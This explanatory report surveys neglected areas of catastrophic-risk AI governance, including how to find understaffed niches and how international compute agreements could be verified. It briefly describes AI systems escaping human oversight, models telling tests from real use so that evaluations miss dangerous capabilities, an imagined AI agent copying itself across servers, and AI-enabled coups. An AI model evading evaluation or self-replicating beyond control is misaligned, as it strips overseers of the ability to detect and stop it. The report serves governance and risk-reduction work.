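# Neglected niches within catastrophic-risk AI governance

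## What counts as a neglected niche in catastrophic-risk AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on the scale of a major disaster or worse, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A niche within that part is a distinct governance problem that needs its own skills, contacts or authority. For example, checking whether a foreign government has kept a promise about its data centres is one niche and writing a bill for a provincial parliament is another, because a person who does the first well may not be able to do the second.

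People in the field call a niche "neglected" when hardly anyone works on it. Three people may be enough for some problems but not others, so it helps to have a separate term, "understaffed", for a niche with fewer capable people than the work needs by some stated standard.

### The threats

Most of the worry about catastrophe is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several schemes, including one that divides them differently, into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that come from the spread of AI through society and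 the economy, while the EU's AI Act uses the same word for "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models.

Four threats matter most for the niches. Zershaaneh Qureshi includes all four among the main worries in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Misuse is deliberate harm, such as using a model to help design a pathogen or attack a country's computer networks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In a survey of US national-security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 72% put adversarial misuse among their top three concerns.

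Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop it. Testing gives limited protection against this. Bengio and colleagues found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so an evaluation could miss a dangerous capability.

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group using advanced AI. Ordinary coups need many people to help or at least stand aside. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a large enough workforce of AI systems, especially military ones, could remove that need, which has long helped protect against tyranny.

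Conflict between states is harder to blame on any one actor. Allan Dafoe gives the example of nuclear deterrence in an early essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Deterrence depends on each side's weapons surviving a first strike, and AI that analyses satellite images and undersea sensor data could make those weapons easier to find. Dafoe calls such dangers structural. He compares them with the effects of the combustion engine, which led to both blitzkrieg and climate change, though no single actor could have prevented either by behaving better.

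MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on the judgements of more than 270 experts. According to the accompanying paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they gave five risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic mitigations. These include weapons and cyberattacks and power centralisation, as well as environmental harm and unemployment. Since the experts put all 24 risks on the list above 5%, the survey is better evidence of their concern than of which problem most needs another person working on it.

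### The work

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a community that analyses problems, maps the options and advances concrete proposals. This covers the intellectual work, but proposals also have to be put into practice. For example, the idea that companies should tell the government before they train a very powerful model requires a working office that they can contact.

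A researcher estimates how much compute such a model would take. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Someone then has to draft the rule, which sets out who reports, to whom, how many days in advance, and what happens to a company that doesn't. Advocates take the draft to legislators, usually more than once. Diplomats try to get other governments to adopt compatible rules, so that a developer cannot escape the rule by moving. They may use Track 1 dialogue (between officials), Track 1.5 (between officials and outside experts), or Track 2 (between outside experts only). Finally, somebody must run the institution that receives the reports. This could be an AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks (the British one is called the AI Security Institute).

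These jobs draw on different pools of people. Most US federal roles require citizenship, and many are partisan. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* also warns applicants that political and relationship-building skills matter as much as subject knowledge. Someone who writes excellent papers may lack all of these qualifications. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there are three governance researchers for every advocate, though the series argues for more advocacy and the count depends on who qualifies as an advocate.

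### How a field grows around a gap

In a hypothetical field of 100 people in 2021, two work full-time on a hotline that governments could use to warn one another about a dangerous AI system. The other 98 work on company safety policies, export controls and national regulation. By 2026 the field has 600 people, and four of them list the hotline among their interests.

The hotline now has four people working on it, up from two. Suppose each of the four gives it one day a week. The usual measure here is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work or several people's part-time work that adds up to it. Four days out of a five-day week make 0.8 FTE, down from 2, so the work on this problem would have fallen by 60% while the field grew sixfold.

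Whether 0.8 FTE is too little depends on the job. It may be enough to write a decent paper about hotlines every year. But keeping one person on duty at all hours means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. In practice that means at least five people, and more to cover illness. By that standard the hotline is badly understaffed, and others can dispute this claim because it rests on a specific number.

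Niches can be neglected without anyone behaving foolishly, because new people tend to go where there are already posts, supervisors and training places. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, none of them a hotline, among the places its alumni went. GovAI plans to adapt its programmes to careers outside research and policy, which suggests that its staff see some version of the problem.

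### Four different shortages

The invented hotline is short of workers, but a niche can also be neglected because nobody has worked out what to do, no office has the authority to do it, or no one will fund it. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

Researchers first notice a shortage of papers, and that shortage is real where the basic questions are still open. On AI-enabled power concentration, for example, 80,000 Hours admits that so few people have tried anything that nobody can yet tell what works.

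A problem can have a respectable literature and still lack full-time specialists who know it well enough to advise a minister at short notice. Dafoe guesses that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the papers, in the expertise, credibility and contacts that people acquire while writing them. The historical case behind this guess is more persuasive than the figure. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but when governments tried to bring them under international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details he could not have foreseen and on who took part. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Oppenheimer, and later suffered from Bernard Baruch's poor advocacy. Specialists are also expensive. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, compares the $80,000 to $130,000 that international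 arms inspectors earn with the $500,000 or more that some senior frontier AI engineers earn.

A gap can also persist for lack of authority. International institutions lack enforcement power, as Chatham House observes in a discussion of AI diplomacy, and more expertise won't provide it. Domestic examples are easy to find too. The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, complains in *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) that the United States still does not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a check meant to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong customers. People have recommended this screening for years, and even the US government's own AI action plan includes it.

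Money is the simplest of the four to describe. The same essay mentions that CAIP, one of the few AI policy groups in Washington, failed to get funding even though the author thought its strategy was sound. But projects can also be missing because too few people are available to run them, as when a funder issues a request for proposals (a public call for projects on subjects it names) and receives few good applications.

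A risk can be well researched even when no agency has clear authority to act on it. Suppose a mid-sized country has forty papers on how to stop a runaway AI system in a commercial data centre. One night an operator notices that a customer's AI agent is copying itself to other servers, and she calls the digital ministry. The ministry wrote the national AI strategy but cannot order a shutdown. The telecoms regulator has authority over network operators, but not data centres. The police cannot identify a crime to investigate. The civil-protection agency has a plan for floods, but not for this. All forty papers recommend that "the competent authority" act quickly, but no law specifies which agency that is.

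This niche has forty papers but no responsible officials, so it could fairly be called crowded or empty, depending on which we count. Another paper would not help the operator. Two sentences of statute that name an office and give it the power to order a shutdown would do more for her, although the office would then need a budget and someone who knows which machines to switch off.

### When an empty niche is worth filling

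A small headcount matters to people choosing a career or a grant because of diminishing returns. The first few workers on a problem take the easiest and most valuable tasks, so 80,000 Hours argues that each additional person makes a bigger difference where few others work. In a toy model where progress grows with the natural logarithm of the number of people, going from 10 people to 11 adds about 0.095 units of progress, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 0.001. The eleventh person therefore contributes roughly 95 times as much as the thousand-and-first.

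That only holds if the two problems are alike in every other respect, and they seldom are. The neglected problem may not matter much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament reported by 80,000 Hours, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, put it at 0.38%. 80,000 Hours expects both groups would give higher numbers today. Still, someone who agrees with the superforecasters could reasonably decide that an empty niche isn't worth filling.

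A problem may also matter but not yield to effort, and the niches differ a good deal in this respect. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that checks on AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Nobody can be so definite about preventing coups. For work with China, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* sets out four conditions for a large impact: being in a position to influence the key decisions when they arise, having the judgement to improve them, AI turning out to have major upsides or downsides, and a coordination problem that is solvable but would not solve itself. Purely as an illustration, if each condition had an independent 50% chance, all four would hold one time in sixteen. 80,000 Hours thinks the median person on this path will have little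 impact, but recommends it to suitable people because the rare success could be very large.

A niche may also look neglected because the people working on it describe their work differently. Many judges, officials and academics work against the concentration of power without mentioning AI, so a count of AI specialists will miss them. Coverage can also be overstated. CeSIA's head writes of hearing that an institution was "already covered" and then finding that this could mean one person had given one talk there in 2023. CeSIA would gain if funders worried less about duplication, an interest its head declares, but anyone can check such a claim by calling the institution.

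The toy model has its own defect, which is that it doesn't account for work that needs a minimum team, such as the hotline. One person would leave a round-the-clock desk unattended for most of the week, so the first recruit may achieve very little and the fifth a great deal. An extra person can also do harm. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the AI-driven risk, but it advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

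### Seven niches

Seven problems keep coming up when people list what catastrophic-risk governance lacks.

- Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they agreed to do, for instance by sending inspectors to count the chips in a data centre and examine them for tampering, one of the methods in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements.
- Emergency response is the work of settling in advance who detects an AI disaster, who takes the decisions and who carries them out.
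- Engagement with China means discussing catastrophic AI risk with Chinese officials and the experts who advise them, through any of the three tracks of dialogue.
- Work in compute hosts addresses governments such as those of the Gulf states and India, where large AI data centres stand whether or not the country develops frontier models.
- Lawmaking outside Washington and Brussels consists of drafting and defending AI bills in US state capitals and in other countries' parliaments.
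- Coup prevention looks for laws, technical safeguards and military rules that would stop a small group from using AI to take power.
- Governance of an intelligence explosion prepares institutions for a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

This report covers these seven niches because they recur in separate observers' lists, though the recurrence is stronger for some than for others. On verification, the grantmaker Julian Hazell uses his personal list, *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* (2025), to call for research on how governments would enforce compute rules in practice, and Cankaya calls the challenge urgent and neglected in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. On power concentration, a LessWrong post also titled *Extreme power concentration* makes the same claim as 80,000 Hours, that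 far too few people are working on the problem, though its author belongs to one of the few groups it names. Forethought's *Project Ideas* devotes a whole list to governance during explosive technological growth. The evidence for compute hosts is thinner. One early source, cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, is a 2023 paper by Abungu, Malonza and Adan on whether "apparent bystanders" in the global south can shape the outcome.

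Hazell cautions that most of the areas on his list "aren't totally neglected". People who compile such lists also read one another's. Barnard and Robertson say in *AI governance and strategy* that they often drew on other people's lists to represent something closer to a consensus. Only two or three people may have independently noticed a gap that appears on five lists.

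## How do people find the understaffed problems?

Nobody keeps a register of AI governance jobs that shows which problem each person works on. People looking for gaps instead count staff, interview senior colleagues, score laws against lists of risks, see who answers a funder's call, work backwards from a goal, or survey experts and count papers. Some of these methods can't detect a shortage of people, so the credibility of a claim that a niche is empty depends on which method was used.

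### Counting staff

80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that estimated that 1,100 people work on existential risks from AI, with about 600 FTEs in technical safety research and about 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst's estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100, so the non-technical side seems to have grown fivefold in three years.

To get these numbers, the analyst used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated how many people worked at each from its website, team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. The analyst describes the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess. One version of the non-technical table has 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, and another has 49 with 500.

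Readers soon found mistakes. The table listed Apart Research, a technical safety group, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. That doesn't affect the governance total, but an objection to the entry for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge does. The table gave the centre 25 FTEs, and someone who works there replied that this covered a very broad range of ethics, humanities and governance topics, with perhaps a quarter of it on the governance of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society). The analyst agreed.

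A stricter rule would lower the total considerably. Suppose, as an illustration, that we count only a quarter of the staff at six institutions with broad remits: the Leverhulme Centre (25), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (20), the Ada Lovelace Institute (15), the AI Now Institute (15), Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (5) and the European AI Office (50). Together they have 130 FTEs, of which we would count 32.5, so the total would fall from 489 to about 390. The assumption about the European AI Office alone would remove 37.5 FTEs, more than the whole staff of any other organisation in the table except GovAI.

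The fivefold growth is doubtful too. Of the 45 organisations, 25 already existed by the end of 2022, and they account for 294 of the 489 FTEs. The table uses each organisation's present staff for every year, so 294 is surely too high for 2022. But 100 is probably too low, because the analyst was working from a shorter list then. Growth was somewhere between 1.7-fold and fivefold.

80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be an undercount, since the analysis only includes organisations that openly call themselves AI safety organisations. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. These figures are decent evidence that the field is small, but they don't help anyone choose between niches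 within it. Neither does the table, which sorts organisations under headings such as "governance", "research" and "advocacy". It doesn't show how many of GovAI's 40 people work on verification, for example.

*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, an online map still in its test phase, is meant to show who works on what and where the gaps are. It includes congressional offices, trade unions and investors as well as think tanks, but it covers only the United States and relies partly on visitors to suggest names.

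### Asking senior people

People who run organisations often know things that aren't on any website, for example that a colleague listed under "international governance" left in March. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* draws on this kind of knowledge. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.) Its author went to two conferences around the end of February 2024 and had more than 25 one-on-one conversations about needs and gaps in work on catastrophic risk. Most were with senior managers or researchers, whom the author doesn't name.

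The author's main point was that effort had become better distributed, making especially neglected projects and skills harder to identify. The author still suggested some candidates. The community seemed somewhat too focused on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend, compared with misuse and concentration of power. Very little work dealt with the problems that would remain if AI systems did what their makers wanted, though the author added that most of these problems could not yet absorb many people, which a headcount would not show. People might also be neglecting measures that would help if transformative AI arrived within three years.

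We don't know how many of the 25 said any of this. Concentration of power, for example, would be a much stronger finding if twenty of them had raised it independently than if two had. The author's own interests also shaped the result. When a reader complained that nearly every point was about AI, the author answered that AI had changed most recently, but also that it was a particular interest and so had received more of the questions. In a later comment, the author recalled that several people had mentioned a shortage of people "who can practically get stuff done". The original summary left this out, although it may be the most relevant thing anyone said for most of the niches in this report.

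More interviews would help only if the interviewees came from different circles. In early 2026 Fathom, an American nonprofit that campaigns for independent bodies to evaluate AI systems, commissioned more than 50 interviews for *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* asks what allows a governance model to succeed from one country to the next, and its question included independent evaluation. People asked about evaluation will probably talk about it, whatever else their country lacks.

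### Scoring laws against risks

A coverage matrix is a table with laws and other governance instruments along one side and risks along the other. Someone reads each instrument and scores how fully it addresses each risk. Risks with low scores look like gaps.

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments on how well they cover each of 29 risks. The instruments include the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration that governments issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the safety frameworks of several AI companies. An instrument scores 0 for a risk it leaves out, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The 609 scores average 0.64. Franklin then grouped the risks into eight categories. Of the 168 pairings of an instrument with a category, 58% scored 0 and only 2% (three or four) scored 3. Eleven risks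 had almost no coverage in any instrument, including coordinating an international response to a crisis.

The average score is a poor measure of how well the world deals with a risk. Suppose one binding law deals with a risk thoroughly and scores 3, while the other 20 instruments ignore it. The average is then 3/21, or about 0.14. If all 21 instruments mention another risk in their preambles but do nothing about it, its average is 1.0, seven times as high. The highest score for each risk would be more informative, at least within one country.

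Franklin's results also seem to contain an error. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, scores 2.3 on "alignment and control", against 1.3 for the AI Act. Yet Franklin says no corporate instrument scores a 3 on any individual risk. If the category scores are averages of the individual ones, as they appear to be, the two statements can't both be true, because scores of 0, 1 and 2 can't average more than 2. The overall pattern probably still holds, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact scores.

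The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have tried the same thing on a much larger scale, using a language model to read the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 documents from CSET's archive. The current version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, covers more than 1,000. Coverage is scored from 1 to 3. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), good coverage requires clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description.

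The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that power centralisation is among the five risks covered by the fewest documents. Yet one of 80,000 Hours' main worries is that small groups could gain unprecedented power through AI. Such mismatches are the most useful thing a matrix can show. But one of the map's most prominent results, CSET's finding that "governance failure" is among the most covered risks, is unreliable because the model did not interpret the term well enough, the MIT AI Risk Initiative now warns.

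Most of the documents in the archive are American, federal, and in English, and many are only proposals, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions against applying the patterns more widely. The archive also leaves out laws that do not directly address AI, so any constitutional rules about who commands the army would not count as coverage of power centralisation.

Fathom's *Peaks and Valleys*, published in January 2026, compares policy gaps in the United States with public concern and with experts' assessments of risk, which gap surveys don't usually do. This helps to separate the gaps that matter from those that concern no one. The two measures may point to different priorities. If the public worries most about faked videos and experts worry most about biological weapons, somebody has to decide whose concern should determine what the next ten people work on. Fathom also asks why governance has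 fallen short, which scores can't explain.

All these matrices measure text, so they are better at finding missing rules than missing workers. If six people have spent three years on a bill that has not passed, the matrix will show a zero. Once the bill passes, the matrix will show a 3, even if the six people then leave and the new regulator cannot hire anyone to replace them.

### Seeing who applies for money

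A funder's call for proposals shows who is willing and able to start work. The largest funder in this field, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), invited work in six areas in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Applicants first wrote a short expression of interest, meant to take no more than an hour. Those who succeeded submitted a full proposal, and a staff member investigated the promising ones. A first grant was typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years.

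Grantmaking staff who read every application can see which topics attract good proposals, which outsiders can't. They may see forty good ideas about company policy and two bad ones about emergencies. But it is hard to tell why a topic attracts so few good proposals. Perhaps nobody cares about the problem, or nobody qualified has heard of the call, or the people who could do the work have secure jobs in a ministry and don't want a two-year grant.

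The conditions also filter out some of the people who might fill a new niche. Coefficient Giving preferred research leaders with a track record and projects at established institutions, and it discouraged applications to found new organisations with broad aims. These precautions are sensible for a funder spending other people's money, but a niche that hardly anyone has worked on will have few people with a track record in it and probably no established institution. People from any country could apply, but a grant to an organisation that US law doesn't recognise as charitable required additional checks, which may be a bigger obstacle for a three-person group in Nairobi than for Oxford.

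Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026. It said it was excited about the applications it had funded and expected its total giving on AI governance to grow, but would move more staff time to "proactively identifying and addressing gaps". This shift is some evidence that it doubted applicants were bringing it the most important missing projects, though it did not say the call had failed to find them.

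The new approach is quick, because a grantmaker who decides that a gap exists can pay someone to fill it without waiting for an application. Its weakness is that the result depends on what a small staff happens to notice. The February 2024 summary described funding as even more concentrated under Open Philanthropy than before the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been another large donor. If Open Philanthropy overlooks a problem, few other funders have enough money to correct the mistake.

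### Working backwards from a goal

One can ask what a good outcome would require, rather than look at what people do now. Emergency planners do a version of this in capability-based planning, where they take a scenario and list the abilities a response would need. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) apply the idea to all of AI governance and arrive at about 400 research questions.

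Barnett and Scher begin with four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies and limited regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back one another's AI progress by threatening to interfere with it. For each, they ask what would have to be true for it to work, what the main difficulties are, and what a successful end would look like.

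Tasks follow from the answers. If countries agree to a halt, governments must make sure that nobody breaks it with the compute they already know about, so someone has to work out how to monitor a data centre that is still allowed to run other software. Companies and governments would also need a plan for an AI emergency. The great advantage of this method is that it can find niches where nobody is working, because it doesn't depend on anyone having proposed a project, a grant or a law.

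The problems people find depend heavily on their goal. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt, and they say their agenda focuses on that scenario. Someone who favours a national project would need people to measure America's lead over other countries, which is less useful to someone trying to stop the race.

A task that several goals share may need different people with different instructions under each goal, so it is not always a safe choice. Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, is needed under both the halt and Light-Touch, for example. But under Threat of Sabotage, security has to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and weak enough for rival countries to see each other's progress and interfere with it. An expert who made the data centres impenetrable would wreck that strategy.

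A list of tasks also doesn't show which ones are understaffed. Barnett and Scher cite some earlier work but do not claim to have reviewed all of it, and they say many of their questions are still one or two steps away from a well-defined project. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) goes some way towards fixing this. Among other things, it separates problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management from problems where people seem to agree on what to do but haven't done it. It then identifies the actors best placed to deal with each problem, such as regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators. This helps a funder decide whom to contact, but it doesn't show whether those actors have the capacity to take on the work.

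### Surveying experts and counting papers

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic ranking of this kind and covers 105 areas of technical research. It deliberately leaves out governance, which it suggests for a future survey. Its method is still worth examining closely because a governance survey would face the same problems.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area. Respondents scored each area's importance out of five, according to whether solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI harms above 100 deaths or $10 billion. They scored tractability according to whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

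Research on how abilities emerge as AI models grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance multiplied by 4.25 for tractability, or 21.25. Only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 4, the average would have dropped to 4.67 and the product to about 19.8, putting it in third place. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

A worse difficulty for finding understaffed problems is that O'Brien and colleagues never asked how many people already worked on each area, so a crowded field and an empty one could get the same score. They also dropped any area with two or fewer ratings on either question. This is statistically reasonable, but they had encouraged people to rate only areas in which they had expertise, so the areas with the fewest experts were the most likely to be dropped. They did contact 45 more researchers to fill in thinly covered categories. Researchers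 surveying governance could avoid the problem by asking every respondent to name people who work full-time on each niche and then checking the names.

Papers are easier to count than people. In *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and found 1,178 on risk and reliability, about one in eight. They used these 1,178 papers to compare leading AI companies with leading universities. Counting papers works for organisations that mainly produce papers, but we would learn little from it about a niche where the work mainly produces briefings for ministers or contacts in Beijing.

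A cruder measure is the number of researchers who list AI governance as a label on their Google Scholar profiles. The analyst behind the 1,100 figure found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Some of the increase will be people new to the subject, and some will be people who just updated their profiles. Job advertisements would be better evidence of demand, since each one means an employer has agreed to pay a salary. But they lag behind need, because a problem that no employer has taken on generates no vacancies, so this measure would show no demand in the emptiest niche.

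### One niche seen seven ways

In an invented case, a data-centre company in a mid-sized country goes bankrupt, and its creditors want to sell 20,000 advanced AI chips to the highest bidder. The niche is making sure that some public authority knows where such chips end up. Three people work on it. A think-tank researcher gives it one day a week, a finance-ministry lawyer gives it half her time, and an intelligence analyst works on it full time, for a total of 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.7 full-time equivalents (FTE).

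| Method | What it would find | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0.2 FTE at most | Only the think tank has a public staff page, which lists the researcher under "governance" |
| Interviews | Nothing, or a sudden consensus | It depends on whether the researcher gave a talk at that month's conference |
| Coverage matrix | Zero for every AI instrument | The court's power to block the sale comes from an insolvency law that doesn't mention AI |
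| Funder's call | One weak application | The lawyer applies, but has no research record |
| Working backwards | An urgent gap | A halt on AI development requires knowing where the chips are |
| Expert survey | No result | Only two people feel qualified to rate it |
| Publication count | One paper, if the search terms are lucky | It appeared in an insolvency law journal |

Of the methods here, only working backwards reliably identifies the problem, but it misses the three people already working on it. Only the funder's call finds the lawyer, who may be the most valuable of the three because she knows how a court can stop a sale. A careful searcher would start from the goal, list the tasks, and then phone the courts, ministries and companies that would have to carry them out. This is slow, which is probably why people seldom do it for more than one niche at a time.

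### Biases that the methods share

People who look for understaffed problems can't list the ones that nobody in their network has seen. For example, the 2024 interviewer talked to people at two conferences, and O'Brien and colleagues began with authors whose papers they already knew.

People who compile lists of gaps read one another's lists, which can lead to underestimates of how many gaps remain undiscovered. A method biologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed shows how large the error can be. Suppose one observer lists 20 gaps, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, so together they have found 25. If they worked independently and every gap was equally easy to notice, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, which leaves five undiscovered. But if the second observer copied six of the shared gaps from the first, she found only nine herself, four of which were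 on the first list. The estimated total is then 20 × 9 / 4 = 45, which leaves 20 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher still, because some gaps are much easier to notice than others and everyone finds the easy ones.

Authors also tend to find gaps that they are equipped to fill. Barnett and Scher expect to choose their own future projects from their list. GovAI, which trains people for AI governance careers, describes expertise and staffing inside key institutions as "uncomfortably scarce", especially in government. These authors may well be right, because people often join or found an organisation after noticing the shortage it exists to fix. But readers can't easily tell a sincere judgement from salesmanship, so it is a good sign when authors also name gaps that their own organisation could do nothing about.

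The counts miss most government work. The table of 45 non-technical organisations includes the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have 85 FTEs between them. It lists no defence ministry, intelligence agency, police force or parliament. One reader also suggested looking through Chinese research institutes for missing entries. These gaps matter more for some niches than others. Most people who think about an intelligence explosion probably work at companies and nonprofits, where a determined searcher can find them. For verification and emergency response, governments would do much of the work themselves, and some of it would be secret. Estimates of how many people work against AI-enabled coups also miss government work. A government might have good reasons not to disclose how many people it has planning for an AI emergency,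 whether the number is fifty or zero.

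## Who could verify an international agreement on AI?

A draft treaty shows what a verifier would have to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would therefore ban repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would reach well beyond the big AI companies.

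The verifier of an international AI agreement needs to know where the chips are, whether anyone has undeclared sites, and what the declared chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), splits the last question in two. The verifier must confirm that the declared computation produced the model and its outputs, and that the model, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. Otherwise a company could submit a harmless model for testing and run a different one. The paper adds that a verified rule may still be a bad one, since a model can stay under a FLOP limit and still be dangerous.

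### Which agreements could anyone check?

In their Oxford Martin study, Harack and colleagues sort agreements into five families and judge whether states could verify one or two examples from each. They found that data-centre checks would be possible within a few years.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
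| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Funding a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency in a computer system | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most proposals for preventing a catastrophe involve emergencies, where verification isn't possible today, or regulation, where it is very limited. But Harack and colleagues deliberately set a hard test. They assumed that developers could spread a training run over many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and spies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. A modest agreement between two fairly open countries could be easier to check.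 The "yes" for data centres depends on five years of serious effort, so it is partly a forecast of how many people will work on the problem.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that verification is probably feasible for many agreements even if states need it very soon, although the vast majority of the methods it examines need years of research first. Until those methods are ready, inspectors can do by hand much of what the missing equipment would do automatically. A government that wants an agreement soon would therefore have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

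### Finding the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Satellites need none, but how well they work depends on the size of the site.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP that lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) needs roughly 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A chip that can deliver 10^15 FLOP per second but achieves 40% of that in practice contributes 4 × 10^14, so the run needs about 3,200 chips. If we assume each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 4.5 MW.

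A 4.5 MW data centre is probably too small to find from orbit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, because large sites need rows of cooling towers that look odd beside a small building. Below 5 to 10 MW, cooling towers are uneconomic, so operators use the same kind of equipment as hospitals and hotels. The evidence comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the sample included nothing close to 4.5 MW. An intelligence agency may also do better than this classifier.

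Electricity records don't solve the problem either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 4.5 MW site would be one of perhaps several thousand data centres, and factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The verifier would also need the local utility's records, which a government hiding a data centre may not pass on.

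The difficulty of verification depends heavily on the treaty's compute threshold. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a training run that size takes 320,000 chips and 450 MW, which is hard to hide. At the 10^24 FLOP threshold in the November 2025 draft, a run takes 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. A cheater could also use a quarter as many chips by running them four times as long.

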